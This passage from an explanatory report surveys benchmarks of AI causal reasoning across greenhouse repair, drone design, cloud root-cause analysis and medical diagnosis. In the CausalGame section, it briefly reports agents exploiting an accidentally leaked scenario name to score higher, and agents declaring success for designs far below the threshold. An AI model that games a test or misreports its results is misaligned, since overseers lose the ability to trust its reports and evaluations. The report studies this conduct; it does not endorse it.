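| Combining two controls that work mainly together | 61% | 50% | 3% |
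| Distrusting records that cover only selected cases | 56% | 50% | 58% |
| Moving a control against the direction of the correlation | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Fixing two independent causes | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| Treating only the subgroup that benefits, and fixing a second cause | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Each 6% for Astra is one success in 18 attempts. Two independent causes are hard partly because an agent that fixes one may recover, say, half the lost output and stop looking for the other. Chen and colleagues report that agents rarely recommended fixes for both causes. In the worlds with a subgroup, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote exactly the right policy for the subgroup three times but left out the fix for the other cause each time.

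The answer key for these worlds came from a program that searched through single controls and combinations of up to three. The program had access to the hidden model and could try any number of fixes, and under those conditions finding the answers did not require general intelligence. The agents lacked a way to find the same combinations with 15 experiments, which may have more to do with search strategy than with breadth of understanding.

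### Notes, memory and more experiments

On each turn, an agent in ACED-REPAIR sees only the situation report, the latest result and its own notes from the previous turn. To use an earlier result, the agent must have written it down or must reload the stored data with code.

When Chen and colleagues supplied the full conversation history instead, GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, went from 4% to 19%. Claude Opus 5.5 found working fixes in 52% of worlds, up from 39%, although its explanations hardly improved. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed no clear change.

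A defender of the claim might say that causal analysis requires specific abilities, including memory. In these worlds, ordinary software could supply much of that memory by sending the model a longer transcript. An engineer who has to remember years of outages needs more than that, but the result shows that a low score can reflect the agent's setup.

Doubling the budget to 30 experiments raised Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance rate from 17% to 30%. With eight experiments, the share of worlds it fixed fell from 39% to 26%, though that drop could be due to chance because there were only 54 worlds.

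### A short script against the best agent

The comparison most relevant to AGI is between the language-model agents and a script that uses no language model. Chen and colleagues wrote the script to take one batch of measurements and rank the controls by how strongly they correlate with output. It tests the top three in both directions, then searches for the best dose of the one or two that performed best. It is limited to 15 experiments, as the agents are.

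| Method | Worlds fixed, out of the 54 |
|---|---|
| Random controls and doses | 13% |
| Learning a causal graph from data, then testing | 46% |
| Ranking by correlation, then testing | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra, average of three runs | 53% |

The script and GPT-6 Astra differ by about one world. Across all 540 worlds, the script fixed 52.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 36.5%.

The script can succeed even though Chen and colleagues designed the worlds to defeat fixes chosen from correlations, because it uses correlation only to decide what to test. If a control correlates with output for an irrelevant reason, the test shows no benefit and the script moves on. The script also tests both directions, which reveals when a correlation points the wrong way. A simple rule for choosing experiments can therefore work without any understanding of greenhouses, as long as the experiments are sound.

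The script had several advantages, however. It was written by people who knew how the worlds worked, and it requests controls by their identifiers, while the agents have to read a description and make requests in words. It also keeps all its data in memory. With the full conversation history, GPT-6 Astra fixed 65% of the worlds in a single run, clearly more than the script, and Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as the script. The names also carry no information about causes, so an agent can't use its background knowledge, which is a language model's main advantage over a script. Chen and colleagues suggest building worlds where such knowledge narrows the search.

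The script can't do the whole job either. It explains the fault poorly, and it didn't fix any world with two independent causes or a subgroup that needed separate treatment. Most importantly, somebody had already divided the greenhouse into controls and signals, which is part of the work in a real outage or diagnosis. The script is therefore good evidence that finding a single fault among listed controls doesn't require general intelligence, but it doesn't show whether making the list does.

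### When the question is already clear

In ACED-QUERY, another part of ACED, the question specifies what the agent should compare. In one task, the agent must choose how a screening program can detect disorders earlier without more false positives. It can request data from a simulated population, either as it is or after an intervention, and has four turns to answer. The right choice is an expanded metabolic panel, which raises early detection from 64.5% to 88.6% and leaves false positives almost unchanged.

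The ranking of the models changes completely between the main set of 70 tasks and ACED-REPAIR. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored as high as 90% on the main set but almost never repaired a system in ACED-REPAIR. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, scored between 41% and 77% on the main set, depending on how Chen and colleagues set up the agent. The four-turn limit may explain part of this, because some agents used up their turns writing code. Still, the reversal is hard to reconcile with the idea that one general ability lies behind all causal work.

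A narrow program did well on these tests too. It uses its data requests on the comparison named in the question and eliminates the weaker interventions one by one. With 10,000 simulated cases per request, it scored 96%, while the best agent, built on Claude Opus 5.5, scored 94%. With 500 cases per request, the program still scored 87%. Simpler policies, including random choice, scored at most 13%, so the tasks are not trivial. But someone had already turned a manager's worry into a named comparison that the program could use.

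Agents in ACED-QUERY also failed after finding strong evidence for the right answer. This happened in about a third of the failed attempts in a version without a turn limit, and choosing better experiments would not have prevented those failures.

### The antenna trap

In ACED-REPAIR, an agent can fix a fault without being able to explain it. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on explanation. Each agent designs a drone to survive a flight through a hostile canyon by dividing armor among seven components, such as the engine, wings and antenna. It has 200 drones, which it can fly in batches on up to ten test flights. It then submits one design, which the simulator flies 1,000 times, and writes a report on why the design works.

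*Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026), led by the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, describes three levels of discovery. *Pipeline automation* means reading papers, writing code and running experiments. *Interactive exploration* adds proposing hypotheses and revising plans after each result. *Mechanism discovery*, which CausalGame tests, means finding the true causal structure despite bias, noise and hidden variables.

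In the scenarios called the antenna trap, a working antenna gives off a signal that enemies can detect. Storms often destroy the antenna, which makes the drone hard to find. The best design therefore leaves the antenna unprotected. After a storm, the antenna's health is

50 − damage + the smaller of (3.5 × armor) and (0.8 × damage),

or zero if that is negative. A working antenna adds 0.75 × health/50 to the usual chance of detection, while a dead one cuts that chance to 30% of its usual value. Suppose a storm does 70 points of damage and the usual chance of detection is 20%:

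| Antenna armor | Health after the storm | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6% |
| 5 | 0 | 6% |
| 10 | 15 | 42.5% |
| 20 | 36 | 74% |
| 40 | 36 | 74% |

An agent that compares armor of 20 with armor of 40 sees no difference and might conclude that the antenna doesn't matter. It has to try armor values near zero, which seem like the worst choice.

The agents' starting records are also misleading because they include only drones that came back. Chen and colleagues compare two sessions. One agent suspected the records and flew the default design again as a check. The records implied that every such drone survived, but only 40% did. The agent then set the antenna's armor to zero, and 92.6% of its final fleet survived. The other agent assumed that antenna armor protects drones. It never tried a value below 20, settled on 40, and lost almost two thirds of its fleet. The decision to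 run a control separated the two agents, although the comparison is not entirely fair because the second agent played a variant with more deceptive records.

Another family of scenarios is based on a historical mistake about cholera. In the 1850s, contaminated water caused more deaths in low-lying areas of London, but William Farr saw that death rates fell with elevation and concluded that altitude protected people. In the game, drones that fly low fail more often because electromagnetic interference is worse at low altitude. The initial data leave out the interference, so the failures seem to be a reason to buy better engines. The best design combines a shield, which removes 37.5% of the interference, with a signal filter, which removes another 55 percentage points.

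### What the survival rates show

Chen and colleagues tested 30 models three times on each of 14 scenarios. Average survival rates ranged from 49.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 68.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. MBZUAI gives a range of 59% to 68%, which leaves out the weakest models. An agent wins by reaching 75%, or 55% in one scenario with noisy weather data. Giving every component the maximum armor, without running any experiments, results in a survival rate of 52.7%.

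The averages understate how well the best models did in most scenarios. Two scenarios, in which conditions change between the test flights and the final one, lower every model's overall average. Models average about 33% in one and 25% in the other. In the noisy-weather scenario, storms occur on 70% of test flights but only 30% of final flights, and the best design for one mix is bad for the other. The standard instructions don't mention the change, so even a perfect analysis of the test flights could lead to the wrong design. Without those two scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 averages 74%. In the six antenna scenarios it averages 79%, which is above the winning threshold.

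The stated optimum is also doubtful. Chen and colleagues calculate that the best antenna design should achieve about 82%, yet Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 92.6% in one antenna scenario. The gap between a model's score and the stated optimum is therefore a poor measure of how much the model has left to learn.

The written explanations are stronger evidence that something important is missing. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning. In the interference scenarios, even the two sessions with near-optimal designs got none. These scenarios are the closest tests so far of whether an agent can think of a cause that is absent from its data, and the instructions warned that some measurements were hidden. Language models graded the explanations and agreed only moderately about causal reasoning, but the agents' designs support the same conclusion. In about 10% of the antenna sessions,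 an agent tried armor of 5 or less and then submitted a design with 10 or more. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 did this after 70% of its drones had survived with armor of 5.

Explanations also helped predict whether good test results would hold up. Among agents with 75% to 85% survival in test flights, those that understood the mechanism did 3 points better in the final flight than in testing, while the others did 4.5 points worse. An agent that can't explain why a design works is more likely to have been lucky with a small batch, which is a reason to take the poor explanations in ACED-REPAIR seriously.

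More thinking time didn't help. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its normal setting, 67.8% with more reasoning and 65.4% with the most. Removing the bias in the records raised average survival by almost 9 points.

Some agents tried to avoid doing the experiments. An early version of the game accidentally revealed the name of the scenario, and agents that noticed it had a survival rate 18.5 percentage points higher on average. Chen and colleagues fixed this before collecting their main results. In 39 sessions, agents also declared success for designs that fell well short of the threshold. A company that let such an agent decide when an investigation was finished would need an independent check.

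These results don't cover the newest models. CausalGame's *Leaderboard* lists 29 models, none newer than those in the paper. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks first with 70.9%, but the paper reports 64.6% for the same model, so the ranking of the top models is uncertain.

### Is it one ability or several?

Chen and colleagues found that models' rankings in CausalGame were only weakly related to their rankings on other tests. A stronger relationship would be expected if success in these games depended on general ability. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, was below 0.35 for tests of coding, difficult academic questions, tool use and long documents. The highest correlation, 0.48, was with a test of how reliable a model's factual knowledge is. The other tests correlated substantially with one another.

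Noise lowers such correlations, and the models' scores in the game were close together, but noise can't be the whole explanation. The ranking of models that ran experiments step by step correlated at 0.65 with their ranking when they worked from a single prompt. If both rankings measure the same skill, noise alone would reduce a perfect correlation with another test only to about 0.8. The skill therefore seems partly separate from what other tests measure. The argument that AGI would bring such separate skills together supports the popular claim that AGI needs causal reasoning, not the claim that causal reasoning needs AGI.

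If the skill is separate, improving it separately should work. Wu and Lu (2026) tried this in *CauProphet* by changing the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Their harness makes the model keep an explicit list of hypotheses about what affects the outcome and what each action would do. A logic program works out which combinations of hypotheses fit the evidence and suggests observations that would distinguish between them. The model revises its list after each result.

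With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the model, this system won all three runs in each of the two trap scenarios that Wu and Lu tried. Its average survival in those scenarios and a third was higher than the same model's in two ordinary harnesses. Survival fell when Wu and Lu removed the list and the hypothesis checker but kept the tools for causal calculation. Six runs in two scenarios are a small sample, and the harness may suit these games better than a real laboratory. But the model was the same throughout, so it did worse in the ordinary harnesses partly because it lacked a routine for writing down rival explanations and testing them.

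## Engineering: finding the cause of failures

When an online service fails, the engineer on call has to trace the failure back to the fault that started it, which is called *root cause analysis*. The task is much like the repairs simulated in ACED, but with far more data and with customers waiting. Cloud software provides the best evidence on whether machines can do this, because testers can break a system on purpose and so know the true cause. They can then measure whether a machine's answer is correct, using the kind of metric that Hernán and colleagues found missing from causal analysis of observational data.

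### Where the symptom appears and where the fault began

A large online service consists of dozens or hundreds of small programs, called microservices, that send requests to one another. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of records that engineers use to monitor these programs. *Metrics* are measurements over time, such as processor use or response time. *Traces* show which program called which, and *logs* are messages that each program writes as it runs. Faults spread from a broken program to others that depend on it or run on the same machine, so the most obvious alarm may come from a program that is not itself broken.

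*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how several diagnostic systems handle the same failure in an online shop. The address of the shop's inventory service no longer points to any running copy of the program. The shopping cart's requests to inventory therefore fail, and the cart's error rate rises from 1.7% to 32.5%. Inventory reports no errors because its traffic has fallen from about 1,450 requests a minute to none.

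Two statistical programs, NSigma and BARO, look for the metric that rose most relative to its usual variation. Traffic to the inventory service fell, so both programs rank it second to last among 373 metrics. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, found the fault in seven commands. It compared every metric before and during the failure, found log messages about refused connections to inventory, and then checked the timing. Inventory was still serving requests at 01:59:22, and the refusals began one second later.

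General agents also make mistakes. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a telecom system whose response times jumped at around 02:15. The agent found the right time window but named one host's network errors as the cause, because the counter for those errors showed the largest jump. That counter is always erratic when the system is busy. The true cause was a saturated processor on one container (an isolated package in which a program runs), where the processor reading had changed much less in absolute terms.

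For example, suppose the counter averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 2,000, and rises to 9,000. The container's processor use averages 2% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and rises to 90%. The counter has risen by 4,000 and processor use by 88 points, but the counter is 2 standard deviations above its average while processor use is 88 standard deviations above its average.

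Models also confuse symptoms with causes when they work from written incident reports. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) notes that engineers often describe a root cause as "A due to B". Models tended to repeat A, the consequence already mentioned in the report, and miss B, the cause. The automatic scoring gave high marks to one model's answer that correctly named file upload as the affected function but blamed a generic backend problem, when the cause was a configuration change in a load balancer.

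### Scores since early 2025

OpenRCA contains 335 failures from a telecom system, a bank and an online market, with 68 gigabytes of records. For each question, the model is given a half-hour window and must identify some combination of the component that failed, the time and the reason. It chooses components and reasons from lists, and gets no credit if any element is wrong. In early 2025 the best result was 11.34%, by Claude 3.5 running in RCA-agent, which Xu and colleagues built for this task.

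LLM Stats lists 34.9% for the later Claude Opus 4.6. In August 2026, Huang and colleagues reported 44.9% for GPT-5.5 running in Codex. That figure is an average across the three systems and covers only the latest fifth of each system's failures, about 70 cases, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 2025 score. Most of the improvement seems to have come from better models, since GPT-5.5 scored 31.8% on the same cases when run in the old RCA-agent. With software that stores experience from earlier failures, GPT-5.5 averaged 58%.

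In October 2026 Bi and colleagues released RCAtlas, which has 90 cases from eight public collections, including OpenRCA and *RCAEval* (2024), a set of 735 failures that testers caused in three demonstration applications. Running in Codex, GPT-6 Astra named the right component first in 86.7% of the RCAtlas cases. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 85.6%, at about five cents a case. The announcements that AGI had arrived were about Astra, so the nearly identical score of a much cheaper model is evidence that these cases don't require whatever additional abilities Astra has.

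But RCAtlas is easier than OpenRCA. It requires the agent to identify only the component responsible, and it provides the time of the failure and an earlier healthy period. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) points out that OpenRCA provides neither the time of the fault nor a verified healthy period, so the agent has to infer when the fault began.

### General agents and specialized ones

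Huang and colleagues ran four models in a general coding agent and in two agents designed for root cause analysis. The table gives the percentage of failures diagnosed correctly, averaged over OpenRCA and RCAEval.

| | General coding agent | RCA-agent | mABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.2 | 16.8 | 9.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.2 | 24.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.8 | 16.0 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 20.3 | 14.9 | 2.5 |

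The general agent scored highest with every model. Bi and colleagues found the same ordering on RCAtlas with three cheaper models. Three simple harnesses that left the investigation to the model averaged 65% to 77%, five published specialized agents averaged 16% to 53%, and statistical methods without a language model averaged 6% to 39%.

"General" and "specialized" here describe the harness, the program around the language model, and the same models ran in both kinds. The comparison therefore doesn't clearly show that the work needs breadth. The main difference was whether the model or the harness determined what to examine. In the inventory case, a specialized agent called FoA followed a written procedure that had no step for reading logs, and it attributed the failure to the cart. mABC followed the chain of requests and inspected only those that each service received, so it could not detect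 a service that had stopped receiving any.

RCA-agent also did poorly on RCAEval because Xu and colleagues designed it for another test, OpenRCA. It averaged 5.1% on RCAEval, but on OpenRCA it beat the general agent with two of the four models. The results are therefore stronger evidence against rigid procedures than against specialization. Bi and colleagues also did not loosen one agent's procedures to see whether its accuracy improved, which would have tested directly whether rigidity was the cause.

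*EviRCA* (2026) favors the opposite division of labor, in which fixed code extracts the evidence and the model only reasons about it. The RCAtlas results lend this some support. When a fixed program selected the evidence, GPT-6 Astra answered correctly 82.2% of the time in a single call without tools, which is not far below its score in Codex.

A program can also do fairly well without a language model. Pham (2026), in *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis*, observes that a faulty component usually shows trouble both internally, for example in its memory use, and externally, in its response times. Components that depend on it show only the external trouble. A program that combines the two signals ranked the right component first in 68% of 735 failures, taking eight milliseconds for each. Pham proves that this program, which is plainly not a general intelligence, always ranks the true cause first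 under stated conditions. A fault that strains no resource, such as inventory's missing address, may not meet those conditions.

Still, stronger models do better. When Bi and colleagues tested models in Codex, GPT-6 Luna scored 69% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 87%. Most of the difference comes from Luna's inconsistency. Luna solved nearly as many cases as Sol at least once in three attempts, but it solved about a third of all cases in some attempts and not others, compared with 7% to 8% for Sol. Giving either model more time to reason added only two to four points.

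### Knowing one particular system

Huang and colleagues attribute the general agents' remaining errors mostly to unfamiliarity with the system, comparing such an agent to a capable engineer who has just joined the team. In the telecom case, an engineer experienced with the system would have known that the error counter was noisy. That explanation is only partly convincing, because an agent could have measured the counter's normal variation from earlier busy periods. The error may have been due as much to skipping this routine check as to lacking local knowledge.

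Experienced people make the same kind of mistake. At a large cloud provider that the paper calls Company A, an engineer saw active database sessions fall from 391 to 52 during a slowdown and blamed the database. Fixing it didn't help, because the cause was a container whose processor use had risen from 1.6% to 98%. The engineer wrote down how that fault spreads and noted that session counts are unreliable evidence. Six days later, those notes led directly to the faulty container in another incident.

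Huang and colleagues' system, OpsHarness, automates this note-taking. It wraps around a general agent and keeps text files describing the company's system, successful investigations and misleading signals. After each diagnosis, a person marks the answer right or wrong and supplies the actual cause. The software compares successful and failed investigations and proposes changes to the files. It accepts a change only if the agent becomes more accurate or cheaper to run on the cases that prompted the change, and does no worse on a separate set of cases.

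Across the four models, this raised average accuracy on the two benchmarks from 36.1% to 59.0%. Stored experience accounted for 17.6 points of the gain and the initial setup for the rest. In a continuous run, learning helped only when new rules were checked. Accuracy in the last stretch was 83% with the full system, 43% without learning, and 33% with learning but no checks. One unchecked rule, drawn from a few network faults, gave network anomalies more weight, and the agent began to blame network noise for processor and memory faults.

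OpsHarness shows that ordinary files can provide much of the long-term memory that causal analysis might need. Its notes and tools for one system take up about 228 kilobytes, and the language model never changes.

Huang and colleagues also tried OpsHarness on Company A's data, which contain 88 confirmed anomalies that occurred while engineers were making changes. Average accuracy across three models in two general agents rose from 24% to 74%. If they set aside the last fifth of the data for testing, as they did with the benchmarks, those percentages are based on about 18 anomalies.

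In one incident, a business service's queries kept failing, and OpsHarness returned three possible causes. The engineer on call checked them in order, ruled out the first two and confirmed the third, a database synchronization fault. Within an hour, OpsHarness had stored the pattern. When the same failure recurred the next day, OpsHarness put the right cause first and finished in under two minutes.

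This gain is useful, but it applies to repeated faults. Most of OpsHarness's remaining errors were on types of fault it had not seen before. GPT-5.5 in plain Codex, with no stored experience of any of these systems, still diagnosed about half of the benchmark failures, which weakens the argument that new faults require general intelligence. In a smaller group of errors, the records were too tangled to show a pattern. Of those that Huang and colleagues sampled, over 75% were ones that human operators could not diagnose either.

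Giving agents examples of earlier diagnoses doesn't always help. When Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cloud-OpsBench*, DeepSeek V4 Flash improved from 76% to 83% on a shop with 11 microservices but fell from 63% to 55% on a train-booking system with 41. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both systems.

### Right answers without the evidence

Cloud-OpsBench also records whether an agent collected enough evidence to justify its answer. Wang and colleagues caused 754 faults in live systems and saved the replies to thousands of possible diagnostic queries, so every agent can investigate the same incident in its own way. For each fault, they specified the facts an investigator must establish.

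In one case, a currency service gets no traffic because its settings require copies of the program to be labeled both "currencyservice" and "production", and the running copies lack the second label. To confirm this, an agent must check whether any copies are attached to the service, which labels the settings require, and which labels the copies have. An agent that never looks at the copies may still guess the fault correctly.

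GPT-5 named the right component and type of fault in 68% of cases on both systems, but it collected all the required evidence in only about 40%. On the shop, roughly half of its correct answers lacked part of that evidence. To see whether the requirements were too strict, Wang and colleagues examined 100 such investigations by three models. In 73, the agent stopped at a revealing error message without checking the setting that caused it. In 22, the evidence fitted more than one fault. Only five established the cause in a valid way that the answer key did not include.

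Engineers also recognize familiar faults from an error message. If the repair is quick and reversible, trying it is a reasonable way to test the diagnosis. The missing evidence matters more when the repair is risky or when someone needs to know exactly which setting to change.

Faults that slow a system down without producing errors were much harder to diagnose. On the train-booking system, GPT-5 was right in 88% of the easy cases and 89% of the medium ones, but in none of the hard ones, where every component could look healthy. The best of the 11 models was right in 29% of the hard cases. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

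In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) grade the route an agent traces from the fault to the symptom. They know which fault the testers introduced, so they can work forward from it and verify each step by which it spread. Across 500 failures and 11 models, agents named at least one faulty service 76.0% of the time, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path only 61.5% of the time. They identified the exact set of causes in 20.7% of cases. An agent that names the right service along with several that did not cause the failure may still leave an engineer with a lot to check.

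### How much the tests give away

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) penalizes such extra answers. On each of its 59 incidents, an agent scores zero if it misses any true cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of the causes it named that are correct, so an agent that names the only true cause and one wrong one scores 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score at the launch in May 2026, with 47%. GPT-5.6 Sol leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, with 56.2%.

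Some of the penalized answers are arguably true. An agent loses points for naming both the right component and the tool testers used to break it, even though the tool is an earlier cause of the same failure. How far back to trace a failure is partly a matter of convention, and in a company it depends on what someone can fix.

*ORCA-Bench* (Gong, Choi and colleagues) gives agents much less information to start with. A task may begin with a report that "users are reporting site issues", sometimes hours after the trouble started, and some tasks have no fault at all. The best of five leading models found every cause in 25.3% of incidents at medium difficulty, and in 10% of those with the vaguest reports. Removing access to the source code lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points. Traversal, the company behind the test, sells software for this work, so it has an interest in showing that general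 models do poorly at it.

| Test | What the agent starts with | What counts as correct | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCAtlas, by Bi and colleagues | The failure period, a healthy period and a list of components | The first component named | 89% |
| Cloud-OpsBench, by Wang and colleagues | A description of the symptom and lists of components and faults | The component and the type of fault | 78% |
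| OpenRCA, as run by Huang and colleagues | A half-hour window and lists of components and reasons | Every element requested | 58% |
| ITBench-AA, by Artificial Analysis and IBM | A snapshot of the system with its alerts | Every cause, with deductions for extra ones | 56% |
| ORCA-Bench, by Gong and colleagues | A report, which may be vague, and the source code | Every cause | 25% |

The tests used different models and different failures, so the table doesn't measure the effect of the starting information alone. But ORCA-Bench varied how vague the reports were, and vaguer reports lowered accuracy. An engineer who has worked out when the trouble began and which components could be involved has done part of the analysis.

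*Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) found that the faulty service also shows the most prominent symptom in most cases in existing collections, so simple correlation will find it. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* argues that OpenRCA scores measure "bounded telemetry reasoning" and poorly predict performance in a working company.

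Other flaws make the tests too hard. Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases from the eight collections behind RCAtlas and rejected 194. In 56 of those, neither a language model nor an automatic check could find any trace of the fault in the records, so an agent could be right only by luck. Xu and colleagues had anticipated this problem with OpenRCA, where three engineers checked the failures against the records beforehand and cut their number from 412 to 335.

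Averages over several systems can also mislead. In *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) reran 16 methods on 11 systems from three groups of benchmarks, including OpenRCA and RCAEval. When one method's average lead over another was larger than the variation in that lead between systems, the lead held on every system in 14 of 15 comparisons. When the average lead was smaller than the variation, it reversed on at least one system in six of eight comparisons.

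The general agent's advantage over the specialized RCA-agent depended on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the general agent led by 11 points overall but scored 24% on the bank's failures, compared with RCA-agent's 54%. With GPT-5.5, it led by 34 points and did not lose on any system. Hu and colleagues also found that none of the 23 papers they examined had released the case-by-case results that would let others check such claims. RCAtlas addresses part of the criticism by testing every method on the same cases, with the same information and scoring.

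### Outside software

There is little evidence on automated root cause analysis in other branches of engineering. Some methods need a causal graph of the system, which can be hard to get. *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* (2026) notes that graphs drawn by experts are rarely available, and found that methods that learn the graph from data rank causes unreliably, even with several days of data from normal operation. The graph is easier to get for cloud software, where traces supply much of it by recording which program calls which. Nguyen Xuan, Tagliapietra and colleagues (2026), in *ORCA*, name manufacturing as a field that needs causal analysis, but their system is an interactive assistant that a person works with.

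Accident investigations are much better documented, but people carried them out. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, a presidential commission examined how temperature had affected the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Seals had suffered heat damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. The evening before the launch, managers had compared only the flights with damage and saw no clear link to temperature.

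A simple program could have made the full comparison with data from all 24 flights. The managers mistakenly left out the flights on which nothing went wrong, much as some agents in CausalGame relied on records of only the drones that came back. Software benchmarks can't show whether today's agents would ask for the missing flights, because the files in those tests usually already include records of cases without failures.

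## Medicine: diagnosis and the effects of treatment

Physicians face two kinds of causal question. Diagnosis works backward from a patient's symptoms to the disease that produced them. Choosing a treatment requires predicting what a drug or an operation would do to this patient, or to similar patients. A physician can be certain that a patient has had a stroke and still not know whether a statin would prevent the next one. Diagnosis is easier to test, because a biopsy or the later course of the illness often shows which answer was right, whereas nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment.

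### One patient, step by step

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turned 304 case reports from the New England Journal of Medicine into a test called the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench). The journal picks these cases because they are difficult and instructive. A physician or a program starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis.

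A language model called the Gatekeeper is given the full case report and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it specifically. If the report doesn't mention a test, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the original doctors investigated the case differently. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if treatment would be largely the same.

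Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a single language model play five physicians. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little information, and the fifth checks that the orders are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

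Nori and colleagues ran MAI-DxO on one case on the day the journal published it, so the model can't have read the answer in training. A 63-year-old woman was short of breath and swollen, and scans had shown thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels and at the back of her abdomen. MAI-DxO asked 15 questions in three rounds, then listed three possible diagnoses: IgG4-related disease (an immune disorder that scars organs), Erdheim-Chester disease (a rare blood cancer in which immune cells build up in tissues), and lymphoma.

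A cheap blood test for the antibody IgG4 came back normal, and Erdheim-Chester disease became the leading diagnosis. That disease typically hardens the long bones of the legs, and lymphoma seldom does, so MAI-DxO ordered leg X-rays along with a biopsy and a test for a mutation. All three results supported Erdheim-Chester disease, which was the correct diagnosis.

According to the transcript, only the mutation came from the actual patient, and the Gatekeeper generated the IgG4 level, the X-ray findings and the biopsy report. Because the Gatekeeper is given the diagnosis, the results it generates tend to resemble textbook findings, whereas a real biopsy can be ambiguous. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. The human participants got their answers from the same Gatekeeper, so the generated results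 cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on the comparison.

### Accuracy and cost

The 2025 comparison involved 21 generalist physicians, who attempted only the 56 newest cases and could not look anything up. *Science* published a new version of the study in October 2026 that used a newer model and allowed some physicians to use reference material. The 2026 figures below come from DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Science* paper. Costs are estimates based on American prices for visits and tests.

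| | Correct diagnoses | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without reference material, 2025 | 20% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone, 2025 | 79% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 and a budget, 2025 | 80% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined, 2025 | 86% | $7,184 |
| Physicians with reference material, 2026 | 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone, 2026 | 79% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5, 2026 | 83% | $5,430 |
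| MAI-DxO with GPT-5 and a budget, 2026 | 81% | $2,241 |

Most of the accuracy comes from the language model, and the panel mainly saves money. With o3, the panel's gain in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance unless several panels worked in parallel. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel. The panel often saved money by asking questions before ordering tests. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had been drinking hand sanitizer. Used alone, o3 treated antibiotic poisoning as a likely cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel, MAI-DxO, asked the patient about hand sanitizer, and the patient admitted drinking it. A test for toxic alcohols confirmed this, and the total cost was $795.

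Nori and colleagues attribute the high scores to breadth. No physician masters every specialty, but a language model can combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth. This breadth is confined to medicine and is far from covering most cognitive tasks, so it gives little support to the view that diagnosis requires AGI. GPT-5 diagnosed 79% of these cases without the panel, although it falls well short of AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it.

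Earlier programs could choose diagnostic tests well without language models. Nori and colleagues mention expert-level systems for step-by-step diagnosis in kidney disease, pathology and trauma care, the first from 1968. These systems used probability theory to choose the next test. They never spread widely because experts had to supply detailed figures on how each finding relates to each disease. Language models have largely removed that obstacle by learning from text.

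### Was the comparison fair?

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (*AI vs doctors*, 2025) object that the physicians worked without textbooks or colleagues, and that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions. Microsoft banned searching because the published cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), the company also says it wanted a comparison with unaided human performance.

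The 2026 version addresses part of the objection. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), physicians in that comparison could use textbooks and the internet but still got only about 36% right, less than half of MAI-DxO's score. However, they were generalists working alone, and in practice many of them would have referred such patients to a specialist. The study shows that MAI-DxO beats one generalist on very hard cases, but it does not show how the system would compare with a hospital team.

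A more serious problem is that every patient in the original benchmark had something wrong, usually something unusual, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses a disease in healthy people. Suppose that one in 1,000 breathless patients has a certain rare disease, and that a program names it in 80% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. Among 100,000 breathless patients, the program would name the disease correctly in 80 and incorrectly in 999. SDBench measures something like the 80% but provides no information about the 1%.

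For the *Science* paper, the team added 325 cases from a database of emergency admissions, which are closer to ordinary hospital work. MAI-DxO got about 80% right and physicians about 47%, a large lead but smaller than on the journal's cases. But people admitted through an emergency department are also mostly ill, so the rate of false alarms among healthy people is still hard to estimate.

### Real emergency patients

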